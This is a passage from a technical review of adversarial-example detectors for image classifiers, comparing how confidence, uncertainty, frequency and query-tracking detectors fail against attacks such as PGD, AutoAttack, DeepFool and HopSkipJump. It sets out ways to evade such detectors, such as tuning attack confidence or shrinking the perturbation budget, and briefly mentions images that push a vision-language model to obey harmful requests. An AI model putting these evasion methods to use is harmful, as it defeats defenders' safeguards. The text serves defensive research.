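The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also stays large after the input crosses the decision boundary. With respect to the logits, the gradient is p(i) for each wrong class i and p(y) − 1 for the correct class. All of these are close to zero when the classifier is confidently right, which is why Croce and Hein added the DLR loss. When the classifier is confidently wrong, the gradient is close to 1 for the leading wrong class and close to −1 for the correct one, so the attack still has a strong gradient to follow. The leading wrong class tends to pull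 further ahead because its gradient is the largest among the wrong classes, although the loss would also rise if several wrong classes shared the probability.

The table shows a hypothetical picture in a classifier with four classes. The last row is the third row with every logit divided by four.

| State of the picture | Logits: correct, target, two others | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR |
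|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8, 5, 2, 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.46 |
| Just past the boundary | 6.4, 6.5, 2, 1 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Far past the boundary | 2, 14, 2, 1 | above 0.9999 | 12.0 | 0.96 |
| The same, logits quartered | 0.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 0.96 |

The last two rows differ almost fourfold in cross-entropy but have the same DLR, because DLR ignores the scale of the logits. An attack that uses DLR is therefore pushed less toward extreme confidence, although a target with a large relative lead often has high confidence too. This difference hardly matters for an undefended classifier, because the cross-entropy attack finds nearly all the adversarial examples.

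*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) names two versions of BIM, the basic iterative method, which is roughly PGD without the random start. BIM-A stops once the classifier is wrong, and BIM-B runs for all its iterations. As with Carlini-Wagner, the name BIM alone doesn't show which version a paper used.

### How an AUROC can reach 0, or 0.5

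Suppose a detector uses only confidence and treats low values as suspicious. Four clean pictures have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60.

An attack that stops early produces four adversarial pictures at 0.55, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.70. The first three are below all four clean values, which makes 12 correctly ordered pairs. The picture at 0.70 is below three of the clean values, which adds three more. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94.

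A second attack runs on and produces four pictures at 0.999. None of them is below any clean picture, so the AUROC is 0.

Now suppose the test set contains two pictures of each kind, with scores of 0.55, 0.52, 0.999 and 0.999. The detector ranks the first two correctly in all eight of their pairs with clean pictures, and the other two incorrectly in all eight of theirs. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as for a detector that assigns scores at random. Yet someone who saw the four scores could separate these pictures from the clean ones perfectly by rejecting everything below 0.60 or above 0.99.

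A real test set can become a mixture like this unintentionally. The attack might run out of budget just past the boundary on some images and go far beyond it on others, or a researcher might pool several attacks into one set.

### Sixteen detectors for unfamiliar inputs

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives the most striking example. It tests 16 detectors on adversarial images. The detectors were built to flag inputs unlike the training data, such as photographs of things the classifier has no class for, and all of them work with an already trained classifier. The simplest, maximum softmax, uses the classifier's confidence as its score. The energy score is log Σⱼ exp(z(j)), which should be higher for familiar inputs.

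The table gives AUROC for five of the detectors on the full thousand-class ImageNet-1K task, with a ResNet-50 classifier. PGD and FGSM could change each pixel by at most 4/255. Masked PGD could change only a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, but by any amount.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Energy score | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
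| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

Twelve of the 16 detectors scored below 0.06 on PGD. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean pictures, maximum softmax and the energy score accepted every PGD picture.

The energy score probably does worse than maximum softmax because confidence can't exceed 1 but logits can keep growing. In the invented example above, the energy score's log-sum is about 8 for the clean picture and 14 for the one far past the boundary, while confidence rises only from 0.95 to almost 1.

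Mahalanobis distance has the opposite pattern, near-perfect on PGD and at chance on FGSM and DeepFool. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues follow earlier work in attributing its resilience to its use of the features' covariance. A simpler reading is that PGD pushes the features well beyond the region where clean images of any class lie, and that the distance measures this overshoot. The detector would then have little to measure when an attack doesn't overshoot. Mahalanobis scored only 0.30 on PGD in Long and colleagues' experiment, so its performance even on PGD depends on how the detector is set up.

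On CIFAR-10, maximum softmax scored 0.44 on PGD and 0.87 on DeepFool, compared with 0.04 and 0.61 on ImageNet. The classifiers' confidence on clean pictures might explain the gap. A stronger attack on ImageNet can't, because the PGD budget was twice as large on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 95% accurate and presumably very confident about most clean pictures, so PGD pictures could hardly exceed that confidence, while DeepFool's low-confidence pictures stood out. The ImageNet classifier was 76% accurate and had a thousand classes, so it was probably unsure of many clean pictures and extremely confident about fewer. If so, PGD's high-confidence pictures explain both the near-chance score on CIFAR-10 and the near-zero score on ImageNet.

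Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but in Long and colleagues' comparison its scores were close to those for PGD.

### Uncertainty estimates

Confidence is a crude measure of doubt, and researchers have hoped that better measures would avoid the problem. One option, also used in KDBU, is to switch off units at random (dropout) and measure how much repeated runs of the network disagree. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) investigated why one measure of this disagreement, mutual information, seemed to work so well. Dropout had shown some promise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), where a detector based on it caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner pictures on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR, until the attack targeted the detector as well.

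In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) tested three kinds of CIFAR-10 network against attacks that were not designed to evade detection. The networks were an ordinary one, a dropout version of it, and a Prior Network trained to be uncertain about pictures from a different dataset. The attacks were FGSM and two iterative methods, BIM and MIM, a version of BIM with momentum. The ordinary and dropout networks could detect FGSM, but all three networks had AUROCs below 0.5 on BIM and MIM. Malinin and Gales concluded that the networks were less uncertain about the adversarial pictures than about real data. When the detection threshold was set so that false positives and false negatives were equally common, more than 90% of BIM and MIM attacks on the ordinary and dropout networks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection, even at small budgets.

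A fourth network, a Prior Network whose training also included FGSM pictures, reduced that rate to 15% at worst. The rates were also low for every network when the attack pictures came from another copy of the same network, trained from a different random start. This may be partly because transferred attacks fool the classifier less often, and a failed attack counts in the defender's favour here. The overconfidence probably doesn't transfer well either, because the attack raised the logits of a network other than the one under test.

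Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested a more principled source of uncertainty, the Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and predicts by averaging over many samples from that distribution. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest. They averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier gets every clean picture right and every adversarial picture wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50, and a detector that rejects all the clean pictures first scores 12.5.

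On CIFAR-10, three types of Bayesian network scored between 77 and 85 under FGSM and between 20 and 23 under PGD with 40 steps. PGD targeted only the classifier's accuracy. Feng and colleagues also built a two-stage version that directly reduced the uncertainty, but it lowered the CIFAR-10 scores by at most about three more points, so ordinary PGD had already caused nearly all of the drop. The FGSM scores somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the networks still classified 26% to 44% of the FGSM images correctly.

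The one partial exception was a small network on MNIST that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact and most computationally demanding method of estimating the distribution over weights. It scored 63 under PGD, which is above random rejection, but the same method scored 48 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Feng and colleagues also repeated Smith and Gal's detection experiment on pictures of cats and dogs. After they corrected errors in the code, rejecting uncertain pictures worked no better than rejecting pictures at random.

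### Rising and then falling with the size of the attack

If overshoot causes these failures, the classifier's uncertainty should peak near the boundary and fall as the attack gets stronger. Tuna and colleagues found this pattern for a single image attacked with BIM. Most of their uncertainty measures were close to their maximum at the budget where the label first changed, then dropped.

Their MNIST results suggest that the picture was typical. When the perturbation budget rose from 0.12 to 0.30 on a 0–1 scale, the AUROC of the dropout-based uncertainty measure fell from 0.93 to 0.60 under BIM and from 0.93 to 0.63 under PGD. It barely changed under FGSM, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. A larger budget makes an attack stronger, and for BIM and PGD, which keep increasing the model's loss, it also made the pictures harder to detect.

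*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) reports a similar rise and fall for four networks whose output is a distribution over class probabilities. Its measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, random scores give about 50%, and the lowest possible value is 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%. On MNIST, PostNet scored 57.7% at the smallest PGD radius, 90.5% at 10 times that radius, and 50.1% at 40 times. On the Segment dataset, three of the four networks started between 76% and 95% and ended between 30.8% and 31.5%. If the two groups were equal in size, almost every adversarial input in the end looked more certain than almost every clean one.

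More iterations can have the same effect as a larger budget. In *SDE-Net* (2020), all the baseline detectors fell below 0.70 on MNIST after 60 PGD iterations. The paper's own method, which also relies on uncertainty, still scored above 0.80 after 100.

Adversarial inputs don't always look more certain than clean ones. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) tested several speech recognition networks on PGD examples and found clearly higher uncertainty on the adversarial recordings than on the clean ones in every network. On CIFAR-10, Tuna and colleagues found that detection of BIM improved from 0.82 to 0.89 with the same dropout-based measure when they doubled the attack's budget.

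The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret, however, because without the underlying scores, a high AUROC does not show whether the detector flagged high or low uncertainty. Tuna and colleagues turned their uncertainty measures into a detector with a logistic regression trained on adversarial examples. If they fitted one for each measure separately, it could have learned to flag unusually low uncertainty, and a rising AUROC would then be compatible with more overconfidence. The same doubt applies to the AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 that Vashagh and Razavi-Far's confidence baseline scored on AutoAttack.

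### Attacks with mixed confidence

In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker sets the model's confidence in the wrong class through κ, that class's lead in logits. If the other classes are negligible, this confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−κ)), which is 0.5 at κ = 0, about 0.73 at κ = 1 and 0.95 at κ = 3.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used this to test detectors on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. For each picture they drew κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, a range they chose so that the adversarial pictures would have a similar distribution of confidences to the originals. They trained the detectors on these examples with mixed κ, and tested them on new examples of the same kind and on separate sets with κ = 0 and κ = 50.

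Their own detector, ML-LOO, blanks out one pixel at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class changes. The changes vary more from pixel to pixel for adversarial images near the boundary than for clean ones. Because this difference disappears at high confidence, ML-LOO also makes the same measurement on units in the middle layers. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Carlini-Wagner, trained on the same attack | Mixed κ, trained on mixed | κ = 0, trained on mixed | κ = 50, trained on mixed |
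|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.990 | 0.649 | 0.445 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.962 | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.966 |
| KDBU | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.623 | 0.829 |
| ML-LOO | 0.995 | 0.840 | 0.711 | 0.988 |

LID and Mahalanobis don't use confidence directly, but mixing the confidence levels still lowered both from above 0.96 to about 0.65. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean pictures, LID caught 6% of the mixed adversarial ones, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. ML-LOO did much better but still missed 58%.

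The first and third columns probably refer to the same kind of picture, since KDBU's results are identical in both, including the detection rates at individual thresholds. If so, LID can separate κ = 0 pictures from clean ones almost perfectly, but the rule it learned from the mixture doesn't work on them. Adding more varied attacks to the training set, the natural response to such a failure, would then have made LID worse at detecting this attack.

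The result was milder for PGD with random budgets between 1/255 and 8/255. LID and Mahalanobis both scored about 0.81 on the mixture. At the high end of the budget range, LID scored 0.94 and Mahalanobis 0.96, but both scored only 0.58 at the low end.

### Reversing the score or rejecting both extremes

Reversing the score is the quickest fix for an AUROC near zero, but it doesn't work for every attack. On ImageNet, a reversed energy score would have reached an AUROC of 0.999 on PGD, but only 0.26 on FGSM and 0.36 on DeepFool.

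Malinin and Gales mention reversal, then propose a better rule that rejects any input whose uncertainty is too far above or below a typical value. The speech recognition detector in effect does this by fitting a bell curve to the uncertainty of clean recordings and flagging any recording with an unlikely value. But the adversarial recordings all had higher uncertainty than is typical of clean ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector catches overconfident ones.

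The table applies both repairs to the four clean confidences from earlier (0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60). The two-sided rule rejects any input with confidence below 0.60 or above 0.99. The last row shows a new attack.

| Adversarial confidences | AUROC with the score reversed | Caught by the two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.52, 0.51, 0.70 | 0.06 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
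| 0.55, 0.52, 0.999, 0.999 | 0.5 | 4 of 4 |
| 0.97, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 of 4 |

The two-sided rule works on the mixture that both one-sided rules fail on. It fails completely on the last attack, whose confidences lie among those of clean inputs, and no other pair of thresholds would help much.

An attack like this is easy to make. The attacker can set κ to about 2.2, which gives a confidence of roughly 0.9, or run PGD and stop when the confidence reaches the desired level. Neither method requires access to the detector, because the attacker can learn what confidence is normal by running the classifier on ordinary pictures. Malinin and Gales went further and built an attack that swaps the probabilities of the two most likely classes. The swap changes the label but not the entropy, which they used to measure the ordinary network's uncertainty. The attack succeeded almost every time against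 that network.

Two-sided rejection also discards clean pictures with very high confidence, which the classifier usually gets right. If most clean pictures have a confidence very close to 1, as with an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, there is little room above them for a second threshold. Using logits instead of probabilities gives more room, but an attacker can choose the logit gap just as easily.

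A more promising fix is to add a signal that works where confidence fails. Tuna and colleagues trained a second network to recover the true class from the classifier's last hidden layer, then checked whether its answer matched the classifier's label. On MNIST, this signal's AUROC on BIM rose from 0.77 at the smaller budget to 0.98 at the larger one, whereas the AUROC for uncertainty fell. Combining all the signals gave 0.96 and 0.99. But the second network had trained on BIM pictures, and the attacks ran with default settings. Attacks designed to leave the classifier moderately confident would be a harder test. The mixed-confidence results for ML-LOO, which also uses inner layers, suggest that the combined score would drop on such attacks.

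### Plotting the scores

Anyone with access to the detector can check for this problem by plotting its scores on successful adversarial pictures next to its scores on clean ones, in a separate histogram for each attack. They can plot the classifier's confidence the same way, but on a stretched scale, because 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost indistinguishable on an ordinary axis. Yang and colleagues use −log(1 − p), which turns 0.9 into 2.3, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. If many values round to exactly 1, the gap between the two largest logits is a better choice.

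The next step is to vary the attack's confidence alone. With Carlini-Wagner, this means raising κ from 0 in small steps until confidence exceeds that of typical clean images. With PGD, it means saving the first misclassified image, the final one and several in between. Each setting needs its own AUROC, since pooling the settings can produce the misleading 0.5 from the worked example.

If a detector depends on low confidence, its AUROC will start high and fall as κ rises, possibly to well below 0.5. If it responds to overshoot, as Mahalanobis distance seems to on ImageNet, its AUROC will start near chance and rise. In both cases the lowest AUROC matters most, because the attacker can choose κ. If the AUROC stays near 0.5 at every κ and the histograms overlap throughout, overconfidence isn't the explanation, and the detector may have no signal for that attack.

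## When the change is small or the attack is new

A detector can also fail because an attack doesn't leave the traces the detector learned to recognise. This is a case of distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. PGD and AutoAttack change nearly every pixel and tend to use most of the perturbation they are allowed, so a detector trained on them can learn to look for fine-grained noise of a certain strength. Minimal-norm attacks such as DeepFool and decision-based attacks such as HopSkipJump end close to the decision boundary, often after a much smaller change, which may leave very little noise for the detector to measure.

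### The trace AutoAttack leaves in the frequencies

The Fourier detector of Lorenz and colleagues is a clear example, because it measures the trace and almost nothing else. For a colour channel X of N by N pixels, it computes

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N), summed over all pixel positions (m, n)

Each F(l, k) is a complex number that describes one wave pattern. Its magnitude gives the pattern's strength, and its angle gives the pattern's position. The detector keeps only the magnitudes, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then learns which combinations of magnitudes indicate an attack.

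In a row of four pixels that all have the value 0.5, the constant pattern has strength 2 and every other pattern has strength 0. If an attack adds 8/255 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 8/255 from the other two, the strength of the pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel rises to 4 × 8/255, or about 0.125. Shifting these changes one pixel to the right doesn't change the strength, so the detector can recognise the pattern wherever it lies. If the attack can change each pixel by only 2/255, the strength is about 0.031, which is harder to distinguish from the natural differences between pictures.

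With a random forest, this image-only detector missed none of the AutoAttack pictures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.7% of those on ImageNet. But its F1 on ImageNet was 87.1, which means it also wrongly flagged about 29% of the clean pictures, if the test set held equal numbers of clean and adversarial ones.

Lorenz and colleagues also applied the transform to feature maps, the grids of numbers that the classifier's layers compute. On APGD with cross-entropy, the detector reached an F1 of 93 to 96 using some early layers but only 68 using the last layer, so it seems to respond more to the fine texture of the change than to its effect on the classifier's decision. On FAB, no single layer gave an F1 above 58.

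### Near chance on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tried the same detector on more attacks. The table shows the image-only version with logistic regression on CIFAR-10. The last column follows from their F1 scores and miss rates, because with equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures

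F1 = 2T / (1 + T + R)

where T is the share of adversarial pictures the detector catches and R the share of clean pictures it rejects.

| Attack | Fools the classifier | F1 | Caught | Clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 97.3 | 98% | 3% |
| PGD | 99% | 91.8 | 91% | 8% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 91.8 | 93% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 48.3 | 45% | 42% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 48.1 | 46% | 44% |

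The detector rejects adversarial images made with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner about as often as it rejects clean ones. The feature maps hardly help, with F1 scores of 54 and 53 respectively.

Lorenz and colleagues drew a separate sample for each attack, so the detector that failed on DeepFool had been trained on DeepFool pictures. The frequencies of those pictures apparently contain too little information for these simple classifiers to detect the attack.

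### How close to the boundary the attacks stop

In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) showed which attacks stop near the boundary. They added random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value to finished adversarial pictures and counted how often the classifier returned to the correct label. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 94.8% to 91.3%. The table shows the noise's effect on adversarial pictures, including those made by RayS, a decision-based attack.

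| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after added noise |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 0% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 0% | 1.2% |
| APGD, targeted | 0% | 1.2% |
| Square | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.8% | 74.6% |
| RayS | 0.04% | 79.2% |
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.4% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between attacks to where each one stops. FAB and DeepFool stop at the smallest change that fools the classifier, and Square and RayS usually stop as soon as they succeed. PGD and APGD go far enough past the decision boundary that random noise almost never moves their examples back across it.

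The budget alone doesn't determine how easily the Fourier detector finds an attack. Square uses the full 8/255, but the detector's F1 on it was only 64, against 94 for APGD with the same budget. Perhaps Square's stripes and squares resemble the edges in ordinary pictures more than APGD's noise does.

The noise test would make a reasonable detector for FAB, since it changes the label of most FAB pictures and few clean ones, but it would miss nearly all PGD pictures. The Fourier detector has the opposite weakness, so combining the two would cover more static attacks than either does alone. An attacker could still try to evade both with a modest change that moves the picture slightly past the decision boundary.

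### A smaller budget can make a better attack

The attacker can also keep AutoAttack and lower its budget. A smaller budget fools the classifier less often but leaves a weaker trace. Undetected success, the product of the attack's success rate and the detector's miss rate, measures the balance. At 2/255, AutoAttack fools the CIFAR-10 classifier on 94.41% of pictures and the detector misses 31.67% of the results:

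0.9441 × 0.3167 = 0.299

So 29.9% of the attacks succeed undetected, more than four times the 7.0% at the standard budget. The full sweep for Lorenz and colleagues' image-only detector with logistic regression is below, with the rejections of clean images again calculated from F1.

| Budget | Fools the classifier | Detector misses | Undetected success | Clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
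| 8/255 | 100% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 10% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 18% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 29% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 44.0% | 24.8% | 37% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 47.3% | 11.0% | 47% |

At 0.5/255 the detector is very close to guessing, but the attack is too weak to benefit. The best budget for the attack lies in between. The peak is uncertain, because each miss rate seems to be based on only 300 adversarial pictures and the gap between 29.9% and 24.8% could be partly luck. With a random forest, the peak moves to 1/255, at 14.9%. The 2021 paper found the same rise and fall, with a peak of 11.3% at 1/255.

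These figures overstate how well the detector works, because its threshold changes with the budget, and it rejects more clean pictures as the budget shrinks. At 2/255 it rejects 29% of clean pictures and still misses almost a third of the attacks. If the threshold were set to allow only 5% false alarms, the detector would miss many more.

The sweep uses the same budget for every picture, though some need a change of 4/255 to fool the classifier and others only 0.5/255. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in effect find a suitable size for each picture, so they can fool the classifier every time without making any change larger than necessary. Their undetected success on this detector is 54 to 55%.

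On ImageNet, AutoAttack loses almost no strength at small budgets. In the 2021 experiments it still fooled the classifier on 99.9% of pictures at 1/255, and 43.6% of the attacks succeeded without being detected by the image-only random forest. But an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per colour value, and Lorenz and colleagues point out that changes of less than half a level disappear when someone saves the picture. The same should apply to DeepFool or FAB pictures that exist only as exact decimal numbers, so a fair test would round them first and check that they still fool the classifier.

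### Is the standard AutoAttack budget realistic?

AutoAttack at 8/255 is the main CIFAR-10 test in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues call this setting "unrealistically strong". They argue that a practical system could filter out such conspicuous changes with a simple detector, and that other attacks fool an undefended classifier just as often but are much harder to notice. They fear that the benchmark could hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

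They also doubt that results on tiny pictures carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet pictures of 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, their image-only random forest missed 11%, 4% and 0.7% of AutoAttack pictures at 8/255, but it missed about half of the DeepFool pictures at all three sizes.

The results show that a high detection score on AutoAttack at 8/255 is easy to get, but not that the budget is wrong. The noise is conspicuous because of how AutoAttack uses the budget. The budget is only an upper limit, so a classifier that resists every change up to 8/255 also resists the inconspicuous changes within 2/255. RobustBench measures how often a classifier can withstand every change within the limit, so it doesn't matter there whether the change AutoAttack finds is easy to see.

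Lorenz and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could keep the full 8/255 and try to shape the change so that the frequencies look normal. The detection rates don't measure how often this would work, because AutoAttack isn't designed to hide its frequencies.

Their claim that other attacks do better even when AutoAttack has its best budget holds on CIFAR-10 but not in all their results. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, AutoAttack at 1/255 fooled the classifier and evaded the image-only random forest 55% of the time, compared with 48% for DeepFool and 46% for Carlini-Wagner. Against the detector that uses feature maps, DeepFool did clearly better, succeeding undetected 53% of the time compared with 24% for AutoAttack at its best budget.

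### The same attack under a different limit

Training on one attack can leave a detector unable to detect even a close variant of it. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained NSS, the detector based on 18 image statistics, on PGD images with ℓ∞ budgets between about 8/255 and half the full pixel range. They then tested it on PGD with other distance limits, such as ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes.

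| Pictures | Rejected, CIFAR-10 | Rejected, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 93% | 99.95% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57% | 96% |
| PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | 14% | 0.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 0.3125 | 9% | 0.4% |
| PGD, ℓ1 15 | 11% | 0.5% |
| Clean | 7% | 0.5% |

On SVHN, the detector falls from near-perfect to exactly chance when the limit on the perturbation is measured in ℓ2 or ℓ1 instead of ℓ∞. The attacks still work. The ℓ2 version with a budget of 0.5 left the CIFAR-10 classifier correct on 5.5% of pictures, and the ℓ1 version on 5.3%.

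Aldahdooh and colleagues may be too hopeful in expecting NSS to do very well if its training includes other attacks. Even though they trained LID separately on each attack, it flagged no pictures, clean or adversarial, on the smallest ℓ1 version of PGD for CIFAR-10. With a slightly larger ℓ1 budget, it caught 48% of the adversarial pictures and rejected 25% of the clean ones. As with JTLA and LiBRe on AutoAttack, more training data can't add information that the detector's measurements lack.

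### Recent tests of transfer between attacks

In newer papers, researchers often train a detector on one attack and test it on others, which is the right kind of experiment. The results can look very good, but they depend on the choice of attacks.

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute 51 numbers from each picture. Nine describe its frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients, and two its edges and texture, while one measures its distance from a reference set of normal pictures. A small classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the picture is adversarial. They trained it on one of FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet (a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet pictures) and tested it on the other three. Accuracy ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%.

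Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. A version trained on PGD had an accuracy of 91.6% on Carlini-Wagner but an AUROC of 0.998. It ranked the pictures almost perfectly, but the threshold it had learned from PGD was in the wrong place. To correct it, the defender would need examples of the new attack, which are not available when an attack is new.

The success on Carlini-Wagner is hard to reconcile with the near-chance result for the Fourier detector, which also uses image frequencies. FeatureLens measures more than frequencies, and the two detectors were tested on different images. But Yang, Liu and colleagues don't give the settings of their Carlini-Wagner attack, and a high κ or a different distance limit would change the images more. They didn't test DeepFool, FAB or any attack that uses only the model's predicted labels.

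They also offer a proof that clean and adversarial pictures are linearly separable, but it draws the dividing line using only one clean picture and its own adversarial copy. Any two different points can be separated this way. A detector needs a single line that works for all pictures, and the proof doesn't establish that one exists.

Another of their experiments fits the idea that detection depends on the size of the change. Against adversarial images designed to make a vision-language model obey harmful requests, detection accuracy was 98% with no limit on the change, 95% at 64/255, 92% at 32/255 and 87% at 16/255. The smallest of these limits is still twice the usual one for CIFAR-10.

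In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a small trainable layer to CLIP's image encoder and trainable prompts to its text encoder, then trained the detector to recognise attacked photographs of faces. They measured its performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for adversarial and clean pictures. After training on FGSM alone, the detector scored above 98% on five other attacks, 94% on TIM and 84% on TIPIM.

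The eight attacks in this test are mostly close relatives. Besides FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, they include:

- RFGSM, which puts a random step before the FGSM step.
- DIM, which randomly resizes the picture between steps.
- TIM, which smooths the gradient so that the change also works on slightly shifted copies.
- TIPIM, a related method for hiding a person's identity from face recognition.

All eight attacks use gradients within a fixed budget, so a detector that has learned to recognise one has probably learned most of what it needs to recognise the others. The high scores therefore give little reason to expect success on a minimal-norm attack. Even among these eight, detectors had the most difficulty with the least similar attack. Detectors trained on TIM or TIPIM transferred better between those two attacks than to the other six, which suggests that the two share a distinctive trace.

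Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with a second budget, and the stronger attack was again easier to detect. The FGSM-trained detector's score on TIPIM rose from 84% to 99% with what appears to be the larger budget, 10/255 instead of 5/255.

### Few measurements for decision-based attacks

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), the paper that introduced HopSkipJump, recommends the attack as a simple first test for new defences.

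Detector papers rarely follow this advice, and published detection rates for single pictures are few. The comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues is one of the few that cover many detectors. Most of its eight detectors did better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | HopSkipJump caught, MNIST | HopSkipJump caught, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | 100% | 68% |
| Feature squeezing | 99.98% | 84% |
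| SFAD | 99.9% | 96% |
| NSS | 99.9% | 21% |
| MagNet | 98% | 0.6% |
| KDBU | 62% | 28% |
| LID | 62% | 88% |
| DNR | 60% | 39% |

MagNet and NSS detect attacks almost perfectly on handwritten digits (MNIST) but poorly on photographs. Two likely reasons are that small changes stand out against the digits' plain backgrounds and that fooling an MNIST classifier usually takes larger changes. A good result on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on photographs.

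LID does better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so closeness to the boundary doesn't defeat every detector. LID and KDBU were also trained on HopSkipJump images, which helps them here. The attack ran for 40 steps with a limit of 100 evaluations, and a longer run would probably have produced smaller changes. These results are too few to show that detectors generally fail on decision-based attacks.

### Watching the sequence of queries

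A decision-based attacker has to send the classifier thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. A defender who runs the classifier as an online service can look for that sequence instead of judging each picture by itself.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects attacks by comparing each new query with earlier ones. It rounds the pixel values to coarse levels, cuts the picture into overlapping windows and computes a hash of each window, a short code that changes completely if the content changes. It keeps a small set of these codes as the picture's fingerprint. If enough of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query, it flags the new one. It compares queries from all accounts, so an attacker gains nothing by opening new ones.

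Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. Boundary Attack took longer to detect, just under 40 queries on average, because it starts from a picture of a different class. When the service refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded. An earlier system flagged less than 2% of the queries in an attack, and attackers who carried on after being flagged succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

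Ordinary users can also send similar pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of stills from fixed cameras. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 in the CIFAR-10 version of the test and 96 in the ImageNet version. When tuned to flag none of them, it caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet.

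Their own system adds a second check when it finds at least 15 similar queries. It tracks the classifier's score across the sequence for the class predicted on the first query. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the score should drift, whereas for unrelated stills it should vary without a pattern. The system applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time, and flags the sequence if the p-value is below 0.025.

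The table below gives the results for the two decision-based attacks in a mixed stream of attack queries, ordinary pictures and camera stills. Each cell gives the share of attack queries caught, then the share of harmless queries flagged.

| Test | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 28% | 73% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 21% | 68% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
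| Boundary Attack, ImageNet | 83% / 49% | 42% / 0% | 98% / 9% |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 98% / 37% | 50% / 0% | 100% / 4% |

The false alarm rates depend heavily on the mix of harmless pictures. Camera stills made up 2,000 of the 7,000 harmless pictures, and most of Blacklight's false alarms came from them. A service that rarely receives camera stills would have fewer false alarms.

### Evading the query check

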